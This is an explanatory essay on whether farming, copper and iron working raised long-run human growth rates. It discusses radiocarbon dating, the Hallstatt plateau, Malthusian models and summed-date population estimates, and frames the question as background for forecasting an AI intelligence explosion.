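# Did farming, copper and iron speed up human history? The evidence, and its use in forecasting an intelligence explosion

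## Three changes in how people lived, and what counts as an acceleration

People in many parts of the world took up farming, copper working and iron working over roughly the last 12,000 years. Farming replaced wild plants and game with crops and herds. Copper and iron gave people metal for ornaments, then for tools and weapons. Histories of economic growth often list all three as points at which human development sped up. That is a narrower claim than saying they mattered, because a technology can change how people eat, fight and bury their dead without making population or output grow faster in the long run.

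The claim also interests people who forecast artificial intelligence. An intelligence explosion is a hypothesised rapid rise in AI capability, driven by AI systems that improve AI. Forecasters have no completed case to study, so they look at earlier periods when growth may have shifted to a faster rate, and ask how often such shifts happen and how large they can be. The economist Robin Hanson's work on "growth modes" is an example of this approach.

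### A rough chronology

Farming began soon after the last ice age, at the start of the Holocene, the warm, fairly stable climate period that began about 11,700 years ago. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* (Richerson, Boyd and Efferson, 2024) links farming to this change in climate. It became easier to live mainly on plants as the abrupt climate swings of the ice age died down, the world became warmer and wetter, and the air held more carbon dioxide.

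In the Fertile Crescent, an arc of land in southwestern Asia, people began domesticating wheat, barley, lentils and peas nearly 11,000 years ago, according to *Brazilian and Mexican experiences in the study of incipient domestication*. The oldest domesticated squash in the American tropics is about 10,000 years old. People in the two regions domesticated plants independently. Shin, Price and colleagues (2020), in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, count about a dozen regions where people separately domesticated plants and animals and settled in villages.

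Farming also arrived gradually within each region. *Between domestication and civilization* estimates that cereals took about 2,000 to 3,000 years to become fully domesticated. The process ended around 7500–7000 BC in western Asia and around 4500–4000 BC in China. Many societies spent a long time between foraging and farming. In *Unravelling domestication*, Gillis, Dal Corso and colleagues (2025) point out that simply dividing people into foragers and farmers leaves out those who cultivated wild species or mixed several ways of getting food.

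The period of development before copper smelting was even longer. *The Beginning of Metallurgy in the Southern Levant* (Garfinkel, Klimscha and colleagues, 2014) divides early copper use in the Near East into three stages. People first made pigments and ornaments from malachite, a green copper mineral. Pieces from two sites in southeastern Anatolia (in modern Turkey) date to about 10,500–8800 BC. Later, people hammered native copper, which occurs naturally as metal and needs no furnace, into beads and other small objects. In the late sixth millennium BC, people in the Balkans and southern Anatolia began smelting, which is heating ore with a fuel that removes the oxygen and leaves the metal. In *Early Balkan Metallurgy*, Radivojević and Roberts (2021) place the earliest copper smelting they recognise in eastern Serbia, around 5000 BC. Specialists still dispute several of these first dates.

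The earliest iron objects came from meteorites. People in Anatolia smelted small amounts of iron from ore early in the second millennium BC, when the metal was so scarce that traders' tablets record prices of up to 40 times its weight in silver. Iron came into wide use almost a thousand years later. The publisher's summary of *Iron and the Iron Age* (2025) on Ancient World Online dates the main spread to between the 12th and 9th centuries BC, over an area that eventually reached from the Atlantic to the North China Plain.

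Farming, then copper, then iron is therefore a fair outline for the Near East and Europe, provided "copper" means smelted copper. Hammered copper fits the order badly. *On the trail of Scandinavia's early metallurgy* dates the first native copper beads and pendants in the Near East to the ninth millennium BC, though Garfinkel and colleagues prefer the seventh. If the older date is right, people there were hammering copper before their cereals were fully domesticated. Radivojević and Roberts think the first people to use copper minerals in the Balkans, about 6200 BC, may have lived by hunting, fishing and gathering. Around Lake Superior in North America, people hammered native copper into knives, awls and spear points from about 6500 BC, long before farming reached them. And the societies of the Andes and Mexico farmed, smelted copper and built cities without smelting iron.

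### Appearance, spread, level and growth rate

Words such as "revolution" cover at least four different events, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

A technology appears when somebody first uses it, and one object can be enough to establish that. Garfinkel and colleagues describe a copper awl, 41 millimetres long, from a woman's grave at Tel Tsaf in the Jordan Valley. They date it to about 5100–4600 BC, centuries earlier than any other metal from the region, and think it came from far away, probably from the Caucasus. If they are right, the people of Tel Tsaf had seen metal, but the awl doesn't show that they could make it or that more than a handful of them ever owned any.

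A technology's spread means how many communities use it and how much they use it. Iron became widespread nearly a millennium after it appeared, so the date of an "iron acceleration" would differ by centuries depending on whether a writer meant iron's appearance or its spread.

A technology raises the level of output or population when it lets people produce more than they otherwise would, or lets more of them live on the same land. It can spread widely without doing either. Copper beads, for example, can reach every village in a region without increasing the harvest. An iron ploughshare or axe might well increase the harvest, but showing this takes evidence from fields, settlements or skeletons, not just a count of iron objects.

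An acceleration is a lasting rise in the growth rate, which means that output or population keeps growing by a larger percentage per year than it did before. A rise to a higher level is not enough, and a numerical example shows why the distinction matters.

### A one-time gain against a faster rate

The most convenient way to express slow growth is the doubling time, the number of years a quantity takes to double at a steady growth rate. If r is the yearly rate written as a decimal, then

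doubling time = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + r) ≈ 0.693 ÷ r

where ln is the natural logarithm and the approximation is very good for small rates. At 0.02% a year (r = 0.0002) a population doubles in about 3,470 years. At 0.04% it doubles in about 1,730. Both would be imperceptible to anyone alive at the time: a village of 500 people growing at 0.04% gains one person every five years.

Suppose a region has one million people and its population has been growing at 0.02% a year. In one scenario, a new technology doubles the food supply once, the population doubles (immediately, for simplicity), and growth then continues at 0.02%. In another, the technology causes no immediate jump in population but permanently raises the growth rate to 0.04%.

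| Years after the change | No new technology | Food supply doubles once | Growth rate rises to 0.04% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 million | 2.00 million | 1.00 million |
| 500 | 1.11 million | 2.21 million | 1.22 million |
| 3,466 | 2.00 million | 4.00 million | 4.00 million |
| 5,000 | 2.72 million | 5.44 million | 7.39 million |

After 500 years, the region with the one-time doubling is far ahead, because the faster growth rate has made the other region's population only about a tenth larger than it would otherwise have been. The two populations are equal after about 3,470 years. By year 5,000, the region with the faster rate has 36% more people, and its lead keeps growing. Economists call the one-time gain a level effect and the lasting change in the rate a growth effect.

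The example also shows how a few scattered estimates can mislead. Suppose an archaeologist knows each region's population only just before the change and 500 years later. Over that period, the region with the one-time doubling grows by an average of about 0.16% a year, eight times the old rate. The region with the true acceleration grows by 0.04% a year, only twice the old rate. The level effect looks like a much bigger acceleration, but it isn't an acceleration, because the region that doubled once grows at the old rate of 0.02% from year 500 to year 5,000.

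A burst of growth after a new technology arrives is weak evidence of an acceleration, because even a one-time rise in population to a new level requires a burst. Growth counts as an acceleration if it stays above the old rate long after the technology has finished spreading and the population has caught up with the food supply. For farming, that means looking thousands of years past the first fields, by which time other inventions had arrived that might explain the faster growth.

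### What an inflection point is

Writers on this subject often call farming or metalworking an "inflection point". In mathematics, an inflection point is where a curve starts bending the other way. The second derivative, which measures how the slope is changing, switches sign there.

Steady percentage growth has no inflection point. Its curve always bends upwards, because the same percentage of a larger number is a larger amount. The region in the example, growing at a constant 0.02% a year, adds about 200 people in its first year and about 540 a year after five millennia. If the rate then jumps to 0.04%, the curve becomes steeper but bends upwards both before and after the jump, so even a textbook acceleration of this sort has no inflection point.

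The share of communities using a new tool often follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again once few communities remain to adopt it. The curve's inflection point is in the middle, where adoption is fastest and about to slow down, which is nearly the opposite of what most people mean by "inflection point". Iron's spread sped up between the 12th and 9th centuries BC, as adoption does in the early part of such a curve, but this doesn't show whether the economy as a whole was growing faster.

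The difference is easier to see on a logarithmic scale, where equal vertical distances represent equal percentage increases. Steady growth appears as a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. A level effect appears as a step from one line to a parallel one, and an acceleration as a bend after which the line stays steeper.

Historical usage is looser. "Inflection point" usually means a period after which things went differently, or faster, without specifying which quantity changed or whether the change lasted. Shin and colleagues use "hinge points" for the places where a curve built from a databank of past societies switches between falling and rising, which a mathematician would call turning points. They reasonably interpret these points as "thresholds" in how societies develop, but a threshold in social organisation is not a measurement of growth.

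### Why population can stand in for output

Nobody recorded what Neolithic villages produced, so estimates of economic growth before modern times rely mostly on estimates of population. The justification is an argument that goes back to Thomas Malthus in 1798. In a Malthusian economy, better technology increases the population in the long run, while income per person stays near subsistence. Since total output is population multiplied by income per person, output then rises roughly in line with population, so population can serve as a measure of output.

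The economists Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, set the argument out as a small model. L is the number of workers, X the fixed amount of land and A the level of technology. Output per worker is

y = (A × X ÷ L)^α

where α is a number between 0 and 1. More people on the same land means less output for each. Parents spend a fixed share γ of their income on children, and each child costs ρ to raise, so the number of surviving children per adult is γ × y ÷ ρ. Population stops changing when each adult has exactly one surviving child. That happens when

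y = ρ ÷ γ

and technology has dropped out of the expression altogether. Income per worker settles at a level that depends only on the cost of children and the share of income that parents devote to them. The population at which it settles does depend on technology:

L = (γ ÷ ρ)^(1/α) × A × X

Double A, and the population eventually doubles too.

The path between the two levels is the burst of growth described earlier. If α is one third, to take an illustrative value, doubling A raises income per worker by 26%, and the next generation is 26% larger. The larger population then lowers income per worker, so each later generation grows by less than the one before. After eight generations, or about two centuries, population is 1.95 times its original size and income per worker is within 1% of where it started. The doubling therefore makes people better off only for a while, and its lasting effect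 is a larger population.

In the model, population keeps growing only if technology, A, keeps improving. If A rises by 0.04% every year, population eventually grows by 0.04% a year too, with income only about 1% above its resting level. So if land and family habits stay the same, a lasting acceleration in population implies a lasting acceleration in A. Estimates of technological progress based on prehistoric population figures rely mainly on this inference. It is hard to tell in advance whether farming had only a level effect or a growth effect as well. Ashraf and Galor treat it as one "large positive shock" to technology followed by a long series of smaller improvements. The shock by itself is a level effect. Farming also had a growth effect only if the later improvements came faster than improvements had among foragers.

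The inference can fail in several ways. Ashraf and Galor let A include soil quality and climate as well as technology, so a better climate would raise population just as a better plough would, and farming began when the climate had become much more favourable. Population can also change while A stays the same, as when the Black Death of 1348–1350 cut population and temporarily raised the survivors' income. Finally, the argument assumes that X is fixed, which does not hold for people who move into empty land, at least until the land fills up.

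Ashraf and Galor tested the theory by comparing countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500 CE. Countries with better technology had denser populations, but technology's effect on income per person was not statistically distinguishable from zero. This is decent support for the assumption in settled agrarian societies. But all three dates fall after farming, copper and iron had spread across much of Eurasia, so applying the Malthusian link to the millennia when people first adopted them is an extrapolation.

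## Dating the beginnings of farming, copper and iron

Archaeologists worked out the order of past technologies from museum collections in the 19th century, but most of the dates have come from radiocarbon dating since about 1950. Both methods affect how sudden a change looks, so they matter to any claim that farming or metal sped up growth.

### The named ages

In the 1810s and 1820s Christian Jürgensen Thomsen, who looked after a collection of antiquities in Copenhagen, sorted it by the material people had used for cutting tools. He proposed an age of stone, then one of bronze (copper alloyed with tin), then one of iron, and checked the order by noting which objects turned up together in graves and hoards. In 1865 John Lubbock split the Stone Age into the Palaeolithic and Neolithic (Old and New Stone Ages), and archaeologists came to link the Neolithic with farming. In the 1870s and 1880s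 Ferenc Pulszky argued for a Copper Age before the Bronze Age, because many early metal tools from Hungary contained no tin.

In *Man Makes Himself* (1936), the archaeologist V. Gordon Childe wrote of a "Neolithic revolution". He explained in a later essay that he meant a change in how people lived, rather than a sudden event, and that this change would have put a visible bend in a graph of population. That is close to a claim of acceleration, but Childe had neither population figures nor a good way of dating the bend.

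Dividing history into ages also makes change look more abrupt than it was. Rose and Meadows (2024) point out in *Dividing time* that archaeologists who sort pots and pins into successive periods end up treating the boundary between two periods as an event, even if the old and new styles overlapped for generations. Archaeologists also tend to define shorter periods where styles changed quickly, so a run of short periods reflects fast change in style, which may be unrelated to how fast the economy was growing.

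### From a bone to a calendar date

Radiocarbon dating works on things that were once alive. Cosmic rays turn some of the nitrogen in the atmosphere into carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon. Plants absorb it from the air, and animals absorb it by eating plants. When a plant or animal dies, it stops taking in carbon, and its carbon-14 decays, halving about every 5,730 years.

A laboratory measures how much carbon-14 remains and converts the result into a radiocarbon age:

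radiocarbon age = −8,033 × ln(F)

where F is the sample's carbon-14 as a fraction of a standard that represents the level in 1950. A bone with F = 0.7366 has a radiocarbon age of 2,456 years "before present", which by convention means before 1950. The constant 8,033 comes from an early and slightly wrong estimate of the half-life, 5,568 years. Laboratories still use it so that old and new results stay comparable, and they correct the error in the next step.

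That step, calibration, is needed because the formula assumes a constant proportion of carbon-14 in the atmosphere, but the proportion has varied. Scientists therefore measure the radiocarbon ages of tree rings whose calendar years they know from counting, and plot these ages against the calendar years to make a calibration curve. *The IntCal20 Northern Hemisphere radiocarbon age calibration curve (0-55 kcal BP)* (2020) uses tree rings back to about 13,900 years before 1950, which covers all of the Holocene. For older periods it adds evidence such as lake sediments, cave deposits and corals. To calibrate a sample, a computer program finds the calendar years in which the curve matches the sample's radiocarbon age, allowing for measurement error, and gives each year a probability. Archaeologists usually report the range that has a 95% chance of containing the true date.

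The width of that range depends heavily on the slope of the curve. In *Pedigree-based Bayesian modelling of radiocarbon dates*, Massy, Friedrich and colleagues (2022) simulated burials from different periods, all with the same typical laboratory error of 25 years either way. One burial, on a steep stretch of the curve, calibrated to 7599–7550 BC, a range of 49 years. Another, on a flat stretch, had a radiocarbon age of 2,456 years and calibrated to 755–415 BC, a range of 340 years.

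### The flat stretch under the early Iron Age

The 340-year range comes from the Hallstatt plateau, a nearly flat part of the calibration curve between roughly 800 and 400 BC. Brehm, Pearson and colleagues (2025) report in *Tracing ancient solar cycles with tree rings and radiocarbon* that any sample from about 750 to 420 BC has a radiocarbon age of about 2,420 to 2,520 years. In the formula, those ages give values of F between 0.731 and 0.740, so F varies by less than one percentage point over more than three centuries.

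The curve is flat because the level of carbon-14 in the air was falling about as fast as carbon-14 decays. A tree ring from 750 BC is 330 years older than one from 420 BC, and in that extra time it lost about 4% of its carbon-14. But it also started with about 4% more, so the two rings now contain about the same amount. Changes in the sun are the usual explanation. Brehm and colleagues found that the sun was unusually quiet from 833 to 705 BC, and a quiet sun lets more cosmic rays reach the Earth, where they make more carbon-14.

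This makes it hard to date events in early Iron Age Europe. Two people who died ten generations apart can have the same radiocarbon age. At San Valentino, a cemetery in northeastern Italy, *A multi-proxy approach to reconstruct chronology, human mobility, and funerary practices* dates the first burials to between 1160 and 867 BC and the end of regular use to between 755 and 407 BC. The community may have used the cemetery for 275 years or for more than 500. A rapid spread of iron tools during the plateau could leave very similar dates to a slow one, so radiocarbon alone often can't show which happened.

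Extra information narrows the ranges. Bayesian models combine radiocarbon dates with other evidence, such as the order of the layers at a site. Massy and colleagues used family trees reconstructed from ancient DNA, which show the order of generations and roughly how far apart they were. In many of their simulations, this made the dates 20% to 50% more precise. Brehm and colleagues measured carbon-14 in single tree rings instead of blocks of several years. The yearly data contain small wiggles from the 11-year solar cycle, and researchers can date a wooden beam with enough rings by matching it to these wiggles, even on the plateau.

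Better methods have moved the start of Denmark's Iron Age earlier. Archaeologists had often put it at about 530–500 BC, but Rose and Meadows put it in the 7th century BC after analysing material from 111 cremation burials in three Danish cemeteries and correcting for the carbon that burning bone picks up from the wood of the pyre. People in Denmark began to extract iron locally at around this transition, so an economic historian who compared growth before and after 500 BC would have set the dividing line too late, perhaps by more than a century.

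The plateau does less damage in the Near East and the eastern Mediterranean, where iron's main spread came before the curve goes flat.

### How seeds and bones reveal farming

Wild cereals drop their seeds when ripe, which botanists call shattering. If people harvest and replant the same crop for many generations, non-shattering plants, which hold on to their seeds, become more common because more of their seeds are harvested. In wheat, barley and rice, the difference leaves a mark on the base of the spikelet, the small unit that carries the grain, and charred spikelet bases can survive for thousands of years. Grains also tend to get larger under cultivation. Archaeologists can measure both changes in layers of different ages to trace how the crop evolved.

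Dorian Fuller, an archaeobotanist at University College London, and various colleagues have argued that these changes usually took millennia. The millets of northern China are a useful test, because people there domesticated different plants from those of the Fertile Crescent. *Millets, dogs, pigs and permanent settlement* (Stevens, Zhuang and Fuller, 2024) places the domestication of broomcorn and foxtail millet between about 8300 and 4300 BC.

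Millet spikelet bases almost never survive, so Stevens and colleagues pieced together the sequence of its domestication from other remains. Some foxtail grains from Donghulin, a site dating to about 9050–7550 BC, already have a domesticated shape. Broomcorn grains began to change in size and shape around 6000 BC. Stone and pottery harvesting knives appeared around 4600–4300 BC, which would make sense if most plants by then kept their seeds when ripe. Foxtail replaced broomcorn as the main crop in central China between about 4300 and 3700 BC, probably because its seed heads had become large enough to give the better harvest. About half of the increase in grain width came after 4000 BC, when the plants were already domesticated by other measures.

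Animal remains fit a similar timetable. Pigs' back teeth in the Yellow River region shrank markedly between 6500 and 5500 BC, a common effect of captivity. Their diet changed later. Millet contains a higher proportion of carbon-13, a stable form of carbon, than most wild plants in northern China, and the difference passes into the bones of whatever eats it. Most pigs from before 5400 BC had lived largely on wild food, while most from after about 4500 BC had eaten a lot of millet. People at Banpo and Gouwan, two villages of 5000–4000 BC, still had a mixed diet, and in most places people ate large amounts of millet only after 4000 BC.

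The figure of 4,000 years depends heavily on Donghulin, and Stevens and colleagues don't know whether people there cultivated continuously. Counted from the first clear change in broomcorn, around 6000 BC, the process still took about 1,700 years, or about 70 human generations. The record also has gaps between 5400 and 4500 BC, and people in some districts may have started cultivating and then stopped.

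Not everyone accepts that domestication had to be slow. Angourakis, Alcaina-Mateos and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Plant Coevolution*, describe a continuing dispute between researchers who favour a protracted process and those who favour a fast one. They built a simulation in which either can happen. It contains a human population and a plant population, each of which raises the number of the other that the environment can support:

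people supported = (number of plants × food value per plant) + people supported by other resources

In the model built by Angourakis and colleagues, more plants feed more people, who tend more plants, and both populations evolve towards types that help each other more. Depending on the settings, this feedback loop takes off or stalls. The model wasn't fitted to any particular case, so it can't show which happened in China. It sets fixed maximums for the land available for plants and the food value of the best plant type, so human numbers level off once both reach those limits. Domestication alone therefore has only a level effect in the model, raising the population without permanently raising its growth rate.

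### Slag, and how to mistake it

Slag is better evidence of smelting than a copper bead, which its maker may have hammered from native copper. Slag is the glassy waste that forms when the rock in an ore melts and separates from the metal. People carried metal away, traded it and melted it down again, but they usually left slag near the furnace. A microscope reveals droplets of copper trapped in smelting slag, and crystals that form only as a very hot melt cools. The slag's chemistry can also indicate what kind of ore was used.

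The smelting in eastern Serbia at about 5000 BC took place at Belovode, a village of the Vinča culture. In 2010 Miljana Radivojević, Thilo Rehren and colleagues reported small pieces of copper slag from the settlement. Although the quantity was tiny, analysis of the slag showed that somebody there had smelted copper, and the settlement layers provided the date. We can infer almost nothing from the slag about how much copper the villagers made.

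In the 1960s, excavators at Çatalhöyük, a large Neolithic settlement in central Anatolia, found a piece of supposed copper slag from about 6500 BC. If it was smelting slag, smelting there was some 1,500 years older than at Belovode. Radivojević and colleagues re-examined the material and concluded in 2017 that it was copper mineral, probably a green pigment from a burial, that had burned accidentally in a fire, and not slag from smelting.

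### Meteorites, ores and the first iron

Early iron poses a different problem, since some of it came from meteorites. Such iron is already metal, as CNRS's *Bronze Age artifacts used meteoric iron* explains, so an iron dagger doesn't prove that anyone could smelt iron.

Meteoritic iron usually contains several per cent nickel and a little cobalt, and most smelted iron contains far less. But nickel content alone can be misleading, because some ores found between Croatia and Iran also contain significant amounts of nickel and cobalt, and corrosion changes the composition of an object's surface. Jambon (2017), in *Bronze Age iron*, therefore measured iron, nickel and cobalt at points on the same object that had rusted to different degrees, and looked at how the ratio of nickel to iron changed alongside the ratio of nickel to cobalt. This separated meteoritic iron from smelted iron even in badly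 rusted pieces. The X-ray device he used does no damage and is portable, which matters because, as he told Scientific American (2017), curators don't like sending their objects to laboratories abroad.

Lab Online's *Bronze Age artefacts made from meteorites* lists objects in Jambon's study, including beads from Gerzeh in Egypt (3200 BC), a dagger from Alaca Höyük in Turkey (2500 BC), and Tutankhamun's dagger, bracelet and headrest (1350 BC). CNRS, the French national research organisation, reports that all Bronze Age iron was meteoritic. Jambon, as quoted in Wikenigma's *Bronze Age iron*, concludes only that "(most or) all" of it was, until a transition around 1200 BC. This weaker claim is safer because it leaves room for the earlier small-scale smelting in Anatolia, whose products could easily be missing from a collection rich in royal and ceremonial pieces. Jambon wants tests on all iron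 objects from 1300 to 1000 BC.

Archaeologists can also misread the remains of furnaces. In the 1950s, Soviet archaeologists excavated a workshop at Kvemo Bolnisi in Georgia and found slag heaps and hundreds of kilos of hematite, an iron oxide. According to ZME Science's *This 3000 year old workshop in Georgia*, they took the workshop for one of the earliest iron-smelting sites, from about 1000 BC. In 2025 Nathaniel Erb-Satullo and Bobbi Klymchuk reanalysed the remains and found that the workers had been smelting copper and had added the iron oxide as a flux, a material that helps the furnace yield more metal.

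Under the new reading, Kvemo Bolnisi is no longer an early iron site, but it offers evidence of how iron smelting may have begun. Erb-Satullo argues, in Cranfield University's *How a 3000 year old copper smelting site could be key*, that the workers recognised iron oxide as a separate material and experimented with it in the furnace. Popular Science's *This ‘funny-looking rock’ holds 3,000 years of Iron Age secrets* links this to an old theory that copper smelters invented iron smelting. The theory is plausible, and Kvemo Bolnisi supports it as an example of the kind of experimentation that could have led to the invention. Iron smelting can't have been invented there, though, because iron was already spreading through the Near East by 1000 BC.

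In January 2025 the government of Tamil Nadu, in southern India, released a report by the archaeologists K. Rajan and R. Sivanantham that traced iron in the state back to about 3345 BC, based on samples from burial urns at Sivagalai. If that is right, people there were using smelted iron well over a thousand years before anyone in Anatolia. Several samples gave dates in the third or fourth millennium BC, so a single laboratory error is unlikely to explain them.

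The main objection is that the samples were charcoal and pottery found with the iron, not the iron itself. Charcoal can be older than the iron if it came from an old tree or an earlier fire, and a rice sample from the same cemetery dated to only about 1155 BC. The excavators also found no furnace or slag from the fourth millennium BC at Sivagalai to show where the metal came from. Dating carbon trapped inside the iron would test the date more directly, and Jambon's method could rule out a meteorite as the iron's source. Until somebody does this work, 3345 BC is best treated as unconfirmed.

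### Three dates for each technology

The date of a technology's first known use is less useful for studying growth than the dates when its use became common and when the whole economy visibly changed, although it is the most likely to make the news. One new grave can move the first known use a millennium earlier, and a new analysis of an old find can move it later again.

| Technology and region | First known use | Common use | Visible effect on the whole economy |
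|---|---|---|---|
| Millet farming, northern China | Cultivation by about 8300 BC | About 4500–4000 BC | More and larger settlements from about 5000–4000 BC; early towns by 2500–2000 BC |
| Copper, Near East and Balkans | Hammered: ninth or seventh millennium BC. Smelted: about 5000 BC | In the Balkans, later fifth millennium BC | None established |
| Iron, Near East and Europe | Meteoritic: about 3200 BC. Smelted: early second millennium BC | 12th–9th centuries BC in the main area of spread; later in northern Europe | None securely dated |

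Only farming has a reasonably clear entry in the last column. Stevens and colleagues report that the largest settlements in northern China covered 10 to 12 hectares before 5000 BC and 15 to 70 hectares by about 4000 BC. By 2500–2000 BC, some covered hundreds of hectares. They attribute most of the population growth to improvements in crops and animals after domestication. If they are right, most of the growth came more than 3,000 years after the first cultivation.

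The blanks for copper and iron don't prove that the metals had no effect. But finds of metal alone can't show when any effect began, and population estimates, which might, have their own problems. If the Tamil Nadu dates are confirmed, the gap between iron's first use and its common use will grow by more than a thousand years, weakening the case for a prompt economic effect.

### Why recent change looks faster

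Even with good dates, comparing the speed of change in two periods is harder than it sounds. Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, collected 573 measurements of how fast the dimensions of human-made things had changed, among them the length of arrowheads, the thickness of pots and the depth of houses dug into the ground. He expressed each as a proportional change per unit of time:

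rate = ln(later size ÷ earlier size) ÷ time between them

The measured rate fell steeply as the time between the two measurements grew. A typical dimension changed by 2.2% over one year, but by only 42% over a thousand years. An arrowhead that grew by 2.2% every year for a thousand years would end up billions of times its original length.

Perreault gives two reasons for the pattern. First, changes in opposite directions cancel out over a long interval. If pots get thicker and then thinner, comparing the first with the last misses most of what happened. Second, the size of a useful object has limits. An arrowhead stops working if it gets too long, so the total change in its length is limited, and dividing that change by a longer interval gives a lower rate.

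This matters for claims of acceleration because older remains are harder to date precisely, so measurements of older periods tend to span longer intervals. In Perreault's data, measuring over an interval ten times longer divides the typical rate of change by about four. If an archaeologist measures change over intervals of a thousand years in the Neolithic and a hundred years in the Iron Age, the Iron Age will look about four times as fast even if nothing sped up. Perreault thinks this explains at least part of the impression that human technology has changed faster in recent periods. The Hallstatt plateau could create a similar illusion within the Iron Age, since archaeologists have to use long intervals between 750 and 420 BC but can use shorter ones afterwards.

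*Game-Changing Innovations* argues that whether the archaeological record looks smooth or stepped depends on how long a period is studied and how finely it is dated. The long quiet periods between the famous "cultural explosions" turn out, on closer study, to contain smaller bursts separated by shorter quiet periods.

The interval effect arises only when growth rates vary. A population growing at a steady 0.04% a year has the same growth rate over ten years or a thousand. But real populations rise and fall, as those of northern China seem to have done several times in the Neolithic. A researcher who compares the fastest century of a well-dated period with the average over a poorly dated millennium will therefore find an acceleration nearly every time. A fair comparison uses intervals of the same length before and after the supposed change.

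Perreault's sample has limits too. Most of it comes from North America, all of it concerns the size of objects, and he doesn't claim that institutions or social norms change in the same way. It may also leave out some of the fastest changes. When one style of pottery abruptly replaces another, archaeologists often can't tell whether the local people changed their habits or new people moved in, so Perreault used only cases where the population seemed to have stayed the same.

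## Radiocarbon dates as a count of people

Seeds, slag and iron objects show that people had a technology, but not how many people there were. To estimate that, archaeologists count radiocarbon dates, as John Rick proposed in 1987. More people burn more wood and leave more bones and food waste, so they should leave more for archaeologists to date. If a region has twice as many dated samples from 5000 BC as from 6000 BC, perhaps twice as many people lived there in 5000 BC.

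### From dates to a population curve

To build a summed radiocarbon record, researchers gather the dates from a region and calibrate each one, which spreads its probability over a range of calendar years. They add up the probabilities for each year. Each date's probabilities total one, so a burial that calibrates to a 49-year range adds a tall, narrow peak, while one from the Hallstatt plateau adds a low hump more than three centuries wide. Researchers take the height of the summed curve as the relative size of the population, and its slope on a logarithmic scale as the growth rate.

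A single large excavation can produce more dates than all the other sites in its district. Researchers often adjust for this by grouping dates from the same site that lie close together, for example each within 200 radiocarbon years of the next, and counting each group as one date.

They may also correct for lost material, since older remains have had longer to rot or wash away. A widely used formula, which Todd Surovell and colleagues published in 2009, estimates how the number of surviving samples would fall with age if people had left the same amount behind every year:

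N(t) = 5.73 million × (t + 2,176)^−1.39

Here t is the age in calendar years before 1950. Researchers divide the summed curve by N(t). According to the formula, material from 6,000 years ago is about 2.4 times as likely to survive as material from 13,000 years ago.

Without this correction, the loss of old material alone would look like accelerating growth. A population of constant size would appear to grow by 0.009% a year around 13,000 years ago, 0.017% around 6,000 years ago and 0.033% around 2,000 years ago.

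### What the method assumes

The central assumption is that the number of dated samples is proportional to the number of people. But archaeologists don't choose samples at random. *Probabilistic Reconstruction of Paleodemographic Signals* (2023) points out that the number of dates from a site depends on the excavator's research questions and budget as well as on how long people lived there.

*A New Approach to Radiocarbon Summarisation* (Heaton, Al-assam and Bard, 2025) describes several ways this could distort the curve. Archaeologists who want to know when a culture began or ended may date its oldest and youngest remains, which creates false peaks at both ends. A well-funded project can produce so many dates that they far outnumber those from smaller projects. And because radiocarbon dating is so imprecise between about 800 and 400 BC, archaeologists may not bother to date samples from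 those centuries. That could produce a false dip in the early Iron Age followed by a false recovery, so summed records are particularly poor evidence about iron in Europe.

Even a perfect sample of dates might measure something other than population. *Radiocarbon data may support a Malthus-Boserup model of hunter-gatherer population expansion* (Freeman, Hard and colleagues, 2021) treats the dates as a record of energy use, because organic waste increases when there are more people or when each person burns and processes more. Farmers who fired pottery and cleared woodland could therefore have left more charcoal per person than foragers did.

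Heaton and colleagues also want archaeologists to stop summing dates altogether. The usual method calibrates each date independently, although the reason for summing them is that they come from one population with a shared history. As a result, the sum has spurious peaks and dips wherever the calibration curve wiggles or goes flat. Their alternative estimates the dates and the changing number of samples per year together, and identifies when that number changes abruptly. They demonstrate it on simulated data and on ice-age humans and large animals in Alaska and Yukon. It is a better way to find a sudden rise or collapse, but it wouldn't by itself reveal an acceleration, because an abrupt change in the number of samples is a change in level.

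Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020), in *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*, are more positive about the method. They sampled 5,000 dates from a simulated population of foragers that rose and fell in cycles of 50 to 100 years. The summed record missed the cycles almost completely but followed the long-term average. This suggests the method is more useful for trends over thousands of years than for individual peaks. But their test assumes unbiased sampling. Biased sampling is probably the larger danger over such long periods, because errors from the calibration curve move dates by a few centuries at most, but archaeologists could undersample an entire millennium.

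### Foragers who grew as fast as farmers

The best-known challenge to the idea that farming sped up population growth used this method and was published in December 2015. In *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, Zahid, Robinson and Kelly summed 7,900 dates from Wyoming and Colorado, after discarding 86 with very large measurement errors. They focused on the period from 13,000 to 6,000 years ago, when people there lived by foraging.

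After correcting for lost material, Zahid and colleagues found that the population grew by an average of 0.041% a year (± 0.003 percentage points), doubling about every 1,700 years. Without the correction, the rate is 0.053%, and the doubling time is about 1,300 years. The correction therefore lowers the growth rate by nearly a quarter, though Zahid and colleagues consider the result insensitive to it.

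The population fluctuated around its long-term trend, staying within a factor of 1.25 of it about half the time and within 1.5 about 90% of the time. Measured over a century, it often grew or shrank more than ten times as fast as the long-term rate. To see whether chance could explain these swings, Zahid and colleagues simulated 1,000 records from a steadily growing population. Some of the tallest peaks could have come from the calibration curve, but many of the other swings were too large to be explained by dating or sampling error.

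Zahid and colleagues compared their result with other estimates. Earlier studies had found growth of about 0.05% a year for North America as a whole and about 0.04% for Australia. The rate in Europe, where people were taking up farming, was similar. A fit to published estimates of world population gave 0.043% a year for the period from 12,000 to 2,000 years ago. They concluded that farming had no direct link to a rise in the long-term growth rate. They think that something common to all humans, such as the global climate or human biology, kept growth near 0.04%.

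*Prehistoric hunter–gatherer population growth rates rival those of agriculturalists* (Bettinger 2016), a commentary on the paper, offers another possible reason for the common rate. It may reflect how quickly people could spread into new habitats without breaking their social ties.

### Why 0.04% is such a delicate rate

A population's growth rate depends on births and deaths through a formula that is approximately

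r = ln(R₀) ÷ T

where R₀ is the average number of daughters per woman who survive to have children themselves, and T is the length of a generation. With T at about 25 years, growth of 0.04% a year means that 100 women in one generation are followed by 101 in the next.

Adding 1% to the number of births turns 101 into 102, which doubles the growth rate. Zahid and colleagues did a fuller version of this calculation, using survival rates from modern hunter-gatherers. They found that foragers needed 4.11 births per woman to grow by 0.04% a year and 4.15 to grow by 0.08%. The exact numbers are uncertain because nobody knows prehistoric death rates, but any population that grows this slowly is similarly sensitive to small changes in births.

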